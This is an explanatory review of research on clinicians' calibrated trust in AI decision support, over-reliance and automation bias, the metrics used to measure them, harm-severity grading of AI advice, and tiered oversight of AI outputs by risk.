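# Clinicians' trust in AI decision support and the effect of tiered oversight on over-reliance and patient harm

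## What are calibrated trust and tiered oversight?

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how good a tool is. In medicine, the term applies to clinicians' trust in AI decision support, which is software that gives patient-specific advice such as a diagnosis, a treatment suggestion or a warning. In tiered oversight, a hospital, regulator or developer sorts the software's outputs by risk and sets a different level of human checking for each class. Both ideas address the problem that the advice is usually right but occasionally dangerous, and a clinician often cannot tell which from reading it.

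A physician might ask a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, when to start HIV drugs in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection, a fungal disease that can inflame the lining of the brain. The model might give a fluent, orderly reply that recommends starting today. Prompt treatment suits most people with HIV, but it is too early for this patient and may harm him. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, gives this kind of premature treatment as an example of the mistakes to expect.

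### Trust and reliance

Trust is a physician's attitude towards the model, and reliance is her behaviour in accepting, changing or rejecting its advice. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. The paper connects trust to reliance through a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only as far as circumstances allow. A physician may trust the model but have no time to open it, or she may doubt it but follow its advice because she doubts herself more.

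*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which trust and reliance diverged. Each of 68 health professionals, most of them nurses, saw 21 short cases with AI recommendations that were deliberately wrong about half the time. Participants’ trust in the wrong recommendations was about three quarters of a point lower than in the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong ones. Much of the research on trust uses ratings like these. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them mainly by asking people to report it.

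Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, as the physician would if she started the HIV drugs today. Under-reliance, or rejecting advice that is right, can also harm patients. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first reading of an ear image differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of those cases and were right in 379 of them. In the 104 cases where they rejected the AI's answer, they were right in only 33.

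However, a physician can agree with a wrong answer without over-relying on the AI, because a hard case can mislead them both independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often physicians' diagnoses matched the AI's main suggestion when it was wrong. After statistical adjustment, physicians who could see the suggestion submitted a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for those who could not. Only the difference between the groups could be due to the AI, and with just 13 physicians it was not statistically significant.

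### Commission, omission and automation bias

Starting the drugs too early would be an error of commission, in which a clinician acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, a clinician misses a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, the model's reply might give the right timing but leave out a dangerous interaction between two of the patient's medicines, and the physician, seeing no warning, might not check for interactions.

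Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both kinds of error in one experiment. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for fictional patients on a simulated system, and planted one genuine prescribing error in every scenario. In some scenarios the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In others it gave faulty alerts, which missed the genuine error and flagged a safe medicine. Students missed the genuine error in 49% of scenarios without alerts and 78% of those with faulty alerts. They withheld a safe medicine in 7% of scenarios without alerts and 64% of those with faulty alerts. The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally incorrect and had included a drug reference in the system for checking.

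Commission errors of this sort have also affected real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In a tenth of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Researchers use the term automation bias for the underlying tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Lyell and colleagues describe it as using the automated cue in place of one's own search for information. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that the effect is reportedly strongest when the system classifies a case as normal. It adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and at the end of a shift. If so, improving a system's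 accuracy could make people less likely to catch each remaining error.

Language models may add to the problem because they write well. Some of the German general practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* named fluent, plausible answers as a source of bias, and most had seen fabricated or contradictory output themselves. The idea is reasonable but has little evidence so far. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes automation bias more likely.

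### Calibration at two levels

A clinician can know how often a system is right overall without knowing which of its answers are right. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 clinical questions correctly, and three physicians use it in different ways.

| Physician's habit | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
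| Accepts nine in ten, at random | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Accepts only the right ones | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The physician who accepts nine in ten at random has matched her reliance to the model's accuracy exactly, and she still follows nine of its ten wrong answers. She also throws away nine good ones. Her acceptance rate is the same as that of the physician who makes no mistakes, so the rate alone cannot tell them apart. (Researchers therefore count useful switches and useful refusals separately, with measures called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.)

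The table also shows the limits of an overall accuracy figure. If a physician knows only that the model is right 90% of the time, every answer looks equally reliable to her. Unless she would be right more than 90% of the time on her own, she does best by accepting every answer, including the ten that are wrong. The figure helps her decide whether to use the model, but it gives her no reason to doubt the advice about HIV drugs in particular.

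Lee and See distinguished three properties of trust. "Calibration" is the match between trust and a system's capabilities. "Resolution" is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, so with poor resolution, a large drop in performance barely changes their trust. "Specificity" is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right moment. A physician with high specificity might trust a model on common drug doses, distrust it on rare infections, and grow warier when the patient's record is incomplete. Clinical researchers now often use "calibration" for all three. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, for instance, defines trust calibration as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the model's recommendations.

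These ideas come from research on aviation and industrial automation. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, trace the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987, when Muir proposed a model for calibrating people's reliance on decision aids. Ten years later, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms misuse, for relying on automation when one should not, and disuse, for rejecting automation that works. Lee and See connected these terms to trust, arguing that trust that exceeds a system's capabilities leads to misuse and trust that falls short of them leads to disuse. Their examples of misuse were the pilots of an Airbus A320 who let the autopilot fly them into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when a faulty navigation system took the ship off course and aground. For disuse, they cited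 paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. As medical examples from before language models, Wong and colleagues cite clinicians who override drug warnings because so many are irrelevant, and the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software failures caused severe harm when operators relied on it too heavily.

Older medical software mostly applied fixed rules to a narrow task, such as checking for drug interactions, and a clinician could learn where it tended to fail. Clinicians can ask a language model almost any question, which makes its weaknesses harder to learn from experience.

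### Tiered oversight

Clinicians cannot examine every AI output with equal care, so tiered oversight matches the level of review to the output's risk. A simple scheme might let low-risk outputs through with occasional audits, require the treating clinician to confirm medium-risk outputs, and hold high-risk outputs until a second clinician has reviewed them. Designers can define risk in two ways, and their choice affects what the tiers can achieve.

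A tier by consequence groups outputs by how much harm an error could do. The European Union's AI Act applies this principle to whole systems. Strong and colleagues note that it requires human oversight measures for systems it classes as high-risk. The same principle can apply to single decisions. In the prescribing experiment, a pharmacist judged one of the nine planted errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

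Tiering by reliability means grouping outputs by how likely each is to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias* reports a trial of this approach. The researchers tested cues about how far to rely on the model's advice while 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases.

Sorting by reliability and sorting by consequence can give opposite results, because rare errors can be more serious than common ones. For example, a hospital might use one model to draft appointment letters and another to suggest drug doses, 10,000 times each. If one letter in ten contains a mistake that takes a phone call to fix, and one dose in a thousand is wrong enough to kill, there will be 1,000 letter errors and 10 dose errors, but the dose errors matter more. Tiers based only on reliability would send the letters for review and let the doses through unchecked. Tiers based only on consequence would send all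 10,000 doses to a human checker, who would see 999 correct suggestions for every wrong one, and a long run of correct suggestions makes people stop checking.

The expected harm from an unchecked output is the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it would do, so a scheme that sorts outputs by only one of these can direct checks to the wrong ones. The two kinds of tier also affect calibration differently, because an accurate reliability label gives the physician a reason to doubt the particular answer about HIV drugs, while a consequence label shows only that a mistake would be serious. A consequence label can still protect the patient if the extra check it triggers is good enough to find the error.

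To test whether tiered oversight helps, researchers have to vary the tiers while keeping the AI system the same. Trials that compare clinicians with and without an AI system measure the effect of the system, so they do not show whether tiers help.

### How many clinicians use AI

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of those who answered the question on use had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports 81%, but this includes another 9% who were unsure which AI applications their practice offered, so 72% is the fairer comparison with 2023. The answers are self-reported. The latest survey also listed 17 applications,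 up from 15, which may account for a little of the rise.

Much of this use is paperwork. About 30% of physicians used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it to document visits, charts or billing codes. The uses closest to clinical decisions were summarizing medical research and standards of care, and helping with diagnosis. From 2024 to 2026, the first rose from 13% to 39% of physicians and the second from 12% to 17%. More than a quarter of respondents had received no training in AI from any source.

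It is less clear how many doctors use AI daily. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports an estimate by OpenEvidence, a health AI platform that draws on medical journals, that 40% of US doctors use its tool every day. That is hard to reconcile with the AMA's survey, in which 39% said they used AI for research summaries at all.

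## How are over-reliance and patient harm measured?

Surveys can measure how many physicians use AI, but not how often they follow its incorrect advice. People's own reports of how much they rely on AI are only weakly related to their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their reports explained only about 18% of the variation in their behavior. Researchers therefore study the decisions people make, and what they can learn depends on how they design the decision tasks.

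### Study designs

In an answer-first study, a clinician reads a case and records her diagnosis or treatment, often with a rating of her confidence. She then sees the AI's advice and either keeps her answer or changes it. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can count how often she abandoned a wrong answer and how often she abandoned a right one. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used this design with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake.

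Few clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, however. Doing so may make them defend that diagnosis, whereas they may never form their own if they see the answer first. Some people also change their minds on a second look whatever the AI suggests, and a study needs a comparison group that reconsiders without advice to measure how many do.

Other studies show clinicians the advice from the start and compare their answers with those of clinicians who work without it. This is closer to normal practice, and randomly allocating people or cases lets researchers estimate the average effect of showing the advice. Cusacovich and colleagues used this design in simulated primary care consultations. But nobody knows what a particular physician would have answered without the AI, so the result is a net figure that doesn't separate the mistakes the advice prevented from those it caused.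 If clinicians get 82 cases in 100 right with the AI and 70 without it, the advice may have prevented 12 mistakes and caused none, or prevented 20 and caused 8.

Clinicians may also ignore a tool that researchers give them. The expanded version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2026 study in which 101 US physicians each wrote management plans for six cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they had a chat window to the language model GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. Plans scored higher on average when AI was available. The difference was larger between plans written with AI and plans written without it, but Wu and colleagues call that comparison non-causal because the choice to use AI may be related to a physician's skill or a case's difficulty.

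Real errors can be too rare to study without a large number of cases. If an AI system is wrong in one case in 50, a clinician has to work through 500 cases to encounter about ten errors. In a seeded-error study, researchers insert the wrong advice themselves, as Lyell and colleagues did with their faulty prescribing alerts. They know where each error is, can decide how dangerous or obvious to make it, and can show the same one to every clinician. They still need a comparison group that does the same cases without the wrong advice.

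Seeding errors makes a study less realistic. About half the recommendations in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues were wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used their model's own mistakes, but they picked the reviews so that half the advice was wrong, although the model was 86% accurate overall. People who see a mistake in every second case may become much warier than clinicians who see one a month. But they may also take less care when no patient is at stake. Seeded-error studies are therefore good for comparing two ways of presenting advice but poor for estimating how often clinicians follow wrong advice on an ordinary ward.

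Logs from a hospital's live software can record which AI drafts a clinician opened during real work, what she changed and what she sent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, published between 2023 and 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. Studies often measured this editing by message length and edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another.

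However, a log doesn't contain the correct answer or the reply the clinician would have written alone. Edit distance also gives every word equal weight, so a physician who adds "go to the emergency department now", which could save a life, has a lower edit distance than one who rewrites a whole message to sound warmer but leaves a wrong dose in it. Measuring over-reliance from logs therefore requires someone to review a sample of drafts and decide which were wrong.

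### Counting useful switches and useful refusals

Schemmer and colleagues designed two measures for studies in which the clinician answers before seeing the AI's advice. Both use only the cases in which the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's and one of the two was right.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the clinician switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where she was first wrong and the AI was right

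Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the clinician kept her right answer ÷ all cases where she was first right and the AI was wrong

A perfect user would score 100% on both. The shortfall in RAIR is under-reliance, and the shortfall in RSR is over-reliance.

Suppose a clinician and an AI system separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a skin lesion needs a biopsy. Both are right in 60 cases, only the AI is right in 20, only the clinician is right in 10, and both are wrong in 10. The AI gets 80 right and the clinician 70. If the clinician then sees the AI's answers and never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, her final score depends on what she does in the 30 disagreements.

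| How the clinician responds | RAIR | RSR | Final answers right | Final answers matching the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 80 | 100 |
| Never follows the AI | 0% | 100% | 70 | 70 |
| Switches in 14 of the 20, holds firm in 8 of the 10 | 70% | 80% | 82 | 86 |
| Switches in 8 of the 20, holds firm in 2 of the 10 | 40% | 20% | 70 | 86 |

The clinician with 82 right answers does better than either she or the AI would alone, which is how Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance when performance is the goal. The clinician in the bottom row also agrees with the AI in 86 cases, but she gets only 70 right, so using it does not improve her score.

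The agreement rate alone does not show this difference, and splitting it by whether the AI was right does not solve the problem. The clinician who never follows the AI still gives the same wrong answer in 10 of the 20 cases the AI gets wrong, because she made those mistakes herself. A study that recorded only final answers would report that she accepted half of the AI's wrong advice, when she ignored all of it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore insist on recording the first, unaided answer.

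RAIR and RSR leave out cases in which the clinician and the AI were both wrong. They therefore don't count a clinician who replaces a harmless mistake with a dangerous one, or one who stops looking after the AI agrees with her error. They can also rest on very few decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded 736 decisions by 46 physicians, of which only 48 counted towards RSR.

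### Better judgement or more acceptance?

RAIR can rise because clinicians get better at recognising good advice, or because they accept more advice of every kind. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for studying how people tell signal from noise, can distinguish these two causes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to disagreements between a person and an AI system. Its hit rate is the share of right advice that the person follows, which is the same as RAIR, and its false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that the person follows, which is 100% minus RSR.

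These rates give two numbers. In the formulas, z converts a percentage into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A clinician with a higher d′ is better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative c means she leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting it. The clinician who scored 82 has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, so her d′ is 1.37 and her c is 0.16.

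Suppose a training course raises her RAIR from 70% to 90%. If her RSR stays at 80%, her d′ rises to 2.12 and she gets 86 cases right. But if her RSR falls to about 53%, her d′ stays the same and her c drops to −0.60, because she has only become more willing to accept the AI's answers. She still gets slightly more cases right, about 83, because the AI is right in most of their disagreements, but the number of wrong answers she adopts more than doubles, from 2 to nearly 5. If an evaluation reported only accuracy, the course would look like a success in both cases.

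In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants tell the two apart.

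In the hotel review experiment, participants who saw no explanations switched to right advice 30% of the time (their RAIR) and to wrong advice 28% of the time (an RSR of 72%). This gives a d′ of almost zero, so the quality of the advice made hardly any difference to whether they switched. Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants were reluctant to switch at all.

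Berger and colleagues found a milder version of this in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. Four were medical, covering skin lesions and colonoscopy, and the others included fake reviews and deepfake videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in an average of 34% of cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and leaned towards ignoring the AI. At these rates, the clinician in the invented example would get about 75 cases right, more than she does alone but fewer than the AI.

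How readily a clinician should accept advice depends on what is at stake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection to people who check AI-assisted work for errors, and gives a formula for the best threshold:

threshold = (chance that a statement is true ÷ chance that it is wrong) × (stakes of a true statement ÷ stakes of a wrong one)

The threshold is how strongly the evidence must point to an error before the checker should change a statement. It equals the ratio of true to wrong statements multiplied by the ratio of the stakes of a true statement to those of a wrong one. The stakes are the benefit of leaving a true statement alone plus the harm of changing it, or the benefit of catching a wrong statement plus the harm of missing it. If nine in ten statements are true and the stakes are equal, the threshold is 9, so the checker should change a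 statement only if what she sees is at least nine times as likely when the statement is wrong as when it is true. If the stakes of a wrong statement are nine times as high, the threshold falls to 1. The paper defines over-reliance as being too lenient for the stakes. A tier that labels reliability would change the first ratio, and a tier that labels consequences would change the second.

d′ and c become infinite if a checker catches every error or none, which happens easily when a test contains only a few errors. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total number of errors. A checker who finds both of two errors then has a hit rate of 2.5 out of 3, or 83%, instead of 100%. The paper recommends combining several test items before estimating anyone's ability.

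### Grading errors by severity

These measures treat a wrong choice of moisturiser and a fatal dose as equal errors. So does the simplest measure of safety, the share of written cases that a clinician or an AI system gets right. To better estimate harm, researchers ask experts how badly each error could hurt a patient.

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), an early example for language models, studied GPT-4's draft replies to patients' messages. Six radiation oncologists reviewed answers to 100 invented questions about cancer, according to *Mass General Brigham* in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. They judged 82.1% of the drafts safe and 58.3% fit to send without editing. They thought that 7.1% could put the patient at risk if left unedited, and that 0.6% could put the patient at risk of death. The radiology news site AuntMinnie,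 in *ChatGPT-4 not reliable in cancer patient messaging*, reports that the risk often arose because the draft did not tell the patient to seek care urgently.

The 7.1% figure applies to the drafts, and the harm to patients would depend on how many of those drafts physicians corrected. AuntMinnie also reports that replies edited by physicians were more similar to the AI's drafts than to replies written from scratch. Physicians may have accepted good material or anchored on whatever the drafts contained, and the similarity is consistent with either explanation.

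Clinicians rated drafts from newer models higher in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026). Six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a five-point scale, drafts from the medical records company Epic averaged 2.95, compared with 4.27 for a system using GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for one using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ratings measured quality, and Cao and colleagues state that the study did not establish clinical safety.

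Many researchers take their definitions of harm severity from the World Health Organization. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) sorts mistaken clinical decisions into five classes of harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Harm is severe if, for instance, the patient needs life-saving treatment or is likely to die sooner.

Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark goes further by grading individual actions, including those an AI system fails to recommend. It uses 100 cases based on real electronic consultations, in which a generalist wrote to a specialist for advice. In one, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asks whether she can continue. In Wu and colleagues' example of a stronger answer, GPT-5.5 recommends cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an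 allergy specialist. In their example of a weaker answer, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommends proceeding with a slower infusion and preventive drugs.

For each case, the researchers listed the actions a physician might plausibly take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the action should be in the plan, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means it should not be in the plan, so recommending it is an error of commission. Errors are severe for actions rated 1 or 9, moderate for those rated 2 or 8, and mild for those rated 3 or 7. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

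Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering, mostly in May and June 2026. The share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any system tested.

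Those percentages assume that a physician treats the AI's answer as a complete plan. If the physician would have ordered a missing test anyway, its omission from the answer does no harm. The automated grader was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates of harm in real clinics.

The benchmark's main score combines the share of a plan's recommendations that are appropriate with the share of all appropriate actions that the plan includes. Mild items have a weight of 1, moderate items 8 and severe items 24. Suppose a case calls for one action whose omission would be severe, one moderate and two mild, for a total weight of 34. A plan that misses only the severe one includes three of the four actions but earns 10 of the 34 points, or 29%. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the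 ranking of models stable, not because they estimated that a severe error does 24 times the damage of a mild one.

The randomised study used the same scoring, which detected under-reliance that a count of wrong answers would have missed. Physicians using GPT-5.4 often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them, and they still scored below the best models working alone. Adding all of its suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the AI's advice alone.

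These measures depend on whether experts agree about harm. In *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs* (2023), 12 physicians judged whether answers to 66 clinical questions contained anything wrong enough to harm a patient. Their agreement was 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No answer was harmful by majority vote, but at least one would have been if a single physician's objection had been enough. NOHARM's experts agreed much more, with ratings within two points of each other for 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions. However, that test is looser because it doesn't correct for chance, and rating one defined action is easier than searching a whole answer for danger.

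AI graders have a similar weakness. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which language models used as judges had an agreement of about 0.04 on absolute scores. NOHARM's automated grader agreed with physicians at 0.80, slightly above the physicians' agreement with one another (0.78). But humans had already rated the harm of each action, so the grader only had to match an answer to their list.

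### Adverse events and patient outcomes

An adverse event is harm that has reached a patient, such as a bleed after an unnecessary blood thinner. Counting adverse events is a much more direct way to measure patient harm, but someone has to notice each event, record it and decide whether the care or the illness caused it. A hospital that introduces closer checking may record more adverse events only because its staff are looking harder. For a fair comparison, reviewers need to search the records of patients with and without AI-assisted care in the same way, without knowing which patients had it.

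Patient outcomes, such as death, readmission or treatment failure, avoid the problem of blame. Researchers follow everyone and compare the groups, as a trial of AI support in Kenyan clinics did. The difficulty is that most patients do well whatever the AI says, so a trial must be very large to detect a difference. For an outcome that affects a proportion p₁ of patients in one group and p₂ in the other, the usual approximation is:

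patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In the formula, 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance (the trial's "power") of detecting a real one. Suppose that treatment fails in 2.0% of patients and a new system would cut this by a quarter, to 1.5%. The trial would need about 10,800 patients per group. Even with that many patients, the result would depend on an expected 216 failures in the group without the system and 162 in the group with it.

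That figure treats every patient as independent. Researchers often assign whole clinics to each group, because a clinician will apply what she learns from the AI to her other patients. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ICC, the intraclass correlation coefficient, measures how similar outcomes are within a clinic. With 200 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.005, the trial needs about 21,500 patients per group.

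A trial of tiered oversight would be even harder, because both groups would have the same AI and the tiers would matter only when it was wrong. If the AI gave wrong advice for 5% of patients, clinicians followed half of that advice, and one in ten of the followed errors made treatment fail, then tiers that halved the number of followed errors would reduce treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.875%. Detecting that difference would take about 190,000 patients per group, before any correction for clustering. Detecting the fall in followed errors, from 2.5% of patients to 1.25%, would take about 1,800 patients per group. A seeded-error study that showed clinicians only wrong advice could detect a fall from 50% to 25% in the share they followed with about 55 recommendations per group, but it would include no patients.

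## Does clinicians' trust follow the accuracy of AI advice?

Clinicians tend to trust wrong advice less than right advice, but the difference is small, and many still accept the wrong advice. Few studies have looked at this directly. Of the 57 studies that measured trust in Strong and colleagues' review, only six measured its calibration, such as how often clinicians' trust was appropriate.

### Ratings and decisions

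An early experiment found that physicians' opinions of advice did not match how they used it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant saw eight cases with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. On a seven-point scale, radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than correct advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower.

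Many physicians still agreed with the wrong advice. Among radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected both, compared with 42% and 17% of the other physicians. Radiologists therefore accepted about half of the wrong advice, and the other physicians about 62%. Gaube and colleagues describe the physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses as susceptible, but chance alone would produce a similar spread. If every radiologist had an even chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both.

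Radiologists also rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from AI, but the supposed source did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses.

Choudhury and colleagues found a similar gap using written cases. Their participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%).

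Part of the explanation is that the difference in trust was small compared with how much the ratings varied, at about 0.42 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct recommendation would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Accepting a recommendation is also a yes-or-no decision, so lower trust changes the decision only if it falls below the clinician's threshold for accepting. Suppose a nurse accepts any recommendation that she rates 4 or higher for trust. She will accept both a right one that she rates 5.5 and a wrong one that she rates 4.7.

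The participants' decisions did follow accuracy to some extent, since they accepted 84% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. In signal detection terms, this gives a d′ of about 1 and a c of about −0.5, so they had some ability to tell right from wrong and leaned towards accepting. They had no good reason to lean that way. They gained ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each mistake, and slightly more than half of the recommendations were wrong. (These values cover all the advice, including any that matched what participants already thought, so they are not comparable with values based only on disagreements.)

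The experiment has several weaknesses. The AI was right only 48% of the time, so the acceptance rates may not apply to systems that are usually right. Participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not verify that they were nurses or physicians. Nurses do not usually make all the diagnoses that the task required. ChatGPT drafted the cases with a 2010 textbook as its reference, and a single physician did the expert review. Right and wrong recommendations came in a fixed order, so some of the difference in trust may reflect the particular cases that came with wrong advice.

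Half of the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted their 50 missing responses as rejections. Without those responses, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of right ones. Counting missing responses as rejections therefore made under-reliance look somewhat worse but hardly changed the over-reliance figure.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

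In another experiment, specialists seemed to ignore the AI instead. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through an email to members of a German professional association. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and it was wrong about five of the 24 images.

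The dermatologists rarely changed their minds. Their RAIR was 10% and their RSR was 86%, and their accuracy rose by about one percentage point. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study switched far more often, with a RAIR of 64% and an RSR of 65%.

Küper and colleagues conclude that the dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong advice. The dermatologists did move their ratings further towards the AI's when its advice was right, but the difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The pattern was reversed for changed answers, as they corrected a wrong answer after right advice in 10% of cases and gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 14%. These rates give a d′ slightly below zero and a c of about 1.2, which indicates a strong tendency to ignore the AI.

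The difficulty of the images and the way answers were scored may explain this reversal. The five images that the AI got wrong were harder for dermatologists, who got them right 51% of the time before seeing any advice, compared with 67% for the others. The researchers also counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 62 to 58 on a malignant lesion therefore went from right to wrong, but one who started at 20 had to move up 41 points to be counted as right.

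The contrast between these dermatologists and Choudhury and colleagues' nurses is also smaller than it looks, because the two studies measured different things. Only Küper and colleagues recorded participants' answers before showing them the advice. After seeing wrong advice, the dermatologists gave a wrong final answer in 625 of 1,115 cases (56%), slightly above the acceptance rate in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment. But in 543 of those 625 cases, they had already been wrong before seeing the advice.

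Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted 374 wrong recommendations, but they might likewise have made some of the same mistakes alone. The share is probably smaller here, because a clinician is less likely to reach one particular wrong diagnosis than to answer a yes-or-no question wrongly.

### Choosing between several answers

Physicians may spot a wrong answer more easily when they can compare it with others. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, asked three US physicians to rank three AI systems' answers to 315 cases with medical images by how willing they would be to adopt each answer. One system was an "agentic" version of OpenAI's o3, which could search the literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators, and which displayed these steps. The others were o3 without those tools and the older GPT-4o. The physicians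 did not know which system had produced which answer.

The agentic version was right in 35% of cases. Physicians ranked its answer first in 95% of the cases it got right and 24% of the cases it got wrong. For o3 without tools, the figures were 47% and 27%.

Yan and colleagues define over-reliance as ranking a wrong answer first, and aversion as ranking a right answer second or third. They found over-reliance on 23.9% of the agentic version's wrong answers (49 answers) and 27.4% of the wrong answers from o3 without tools (67 answers). They found aversion to 4.6% of the agentic version's right answers (5 answers) and 52.9% of the right answers from o3 without tools (37 answers).

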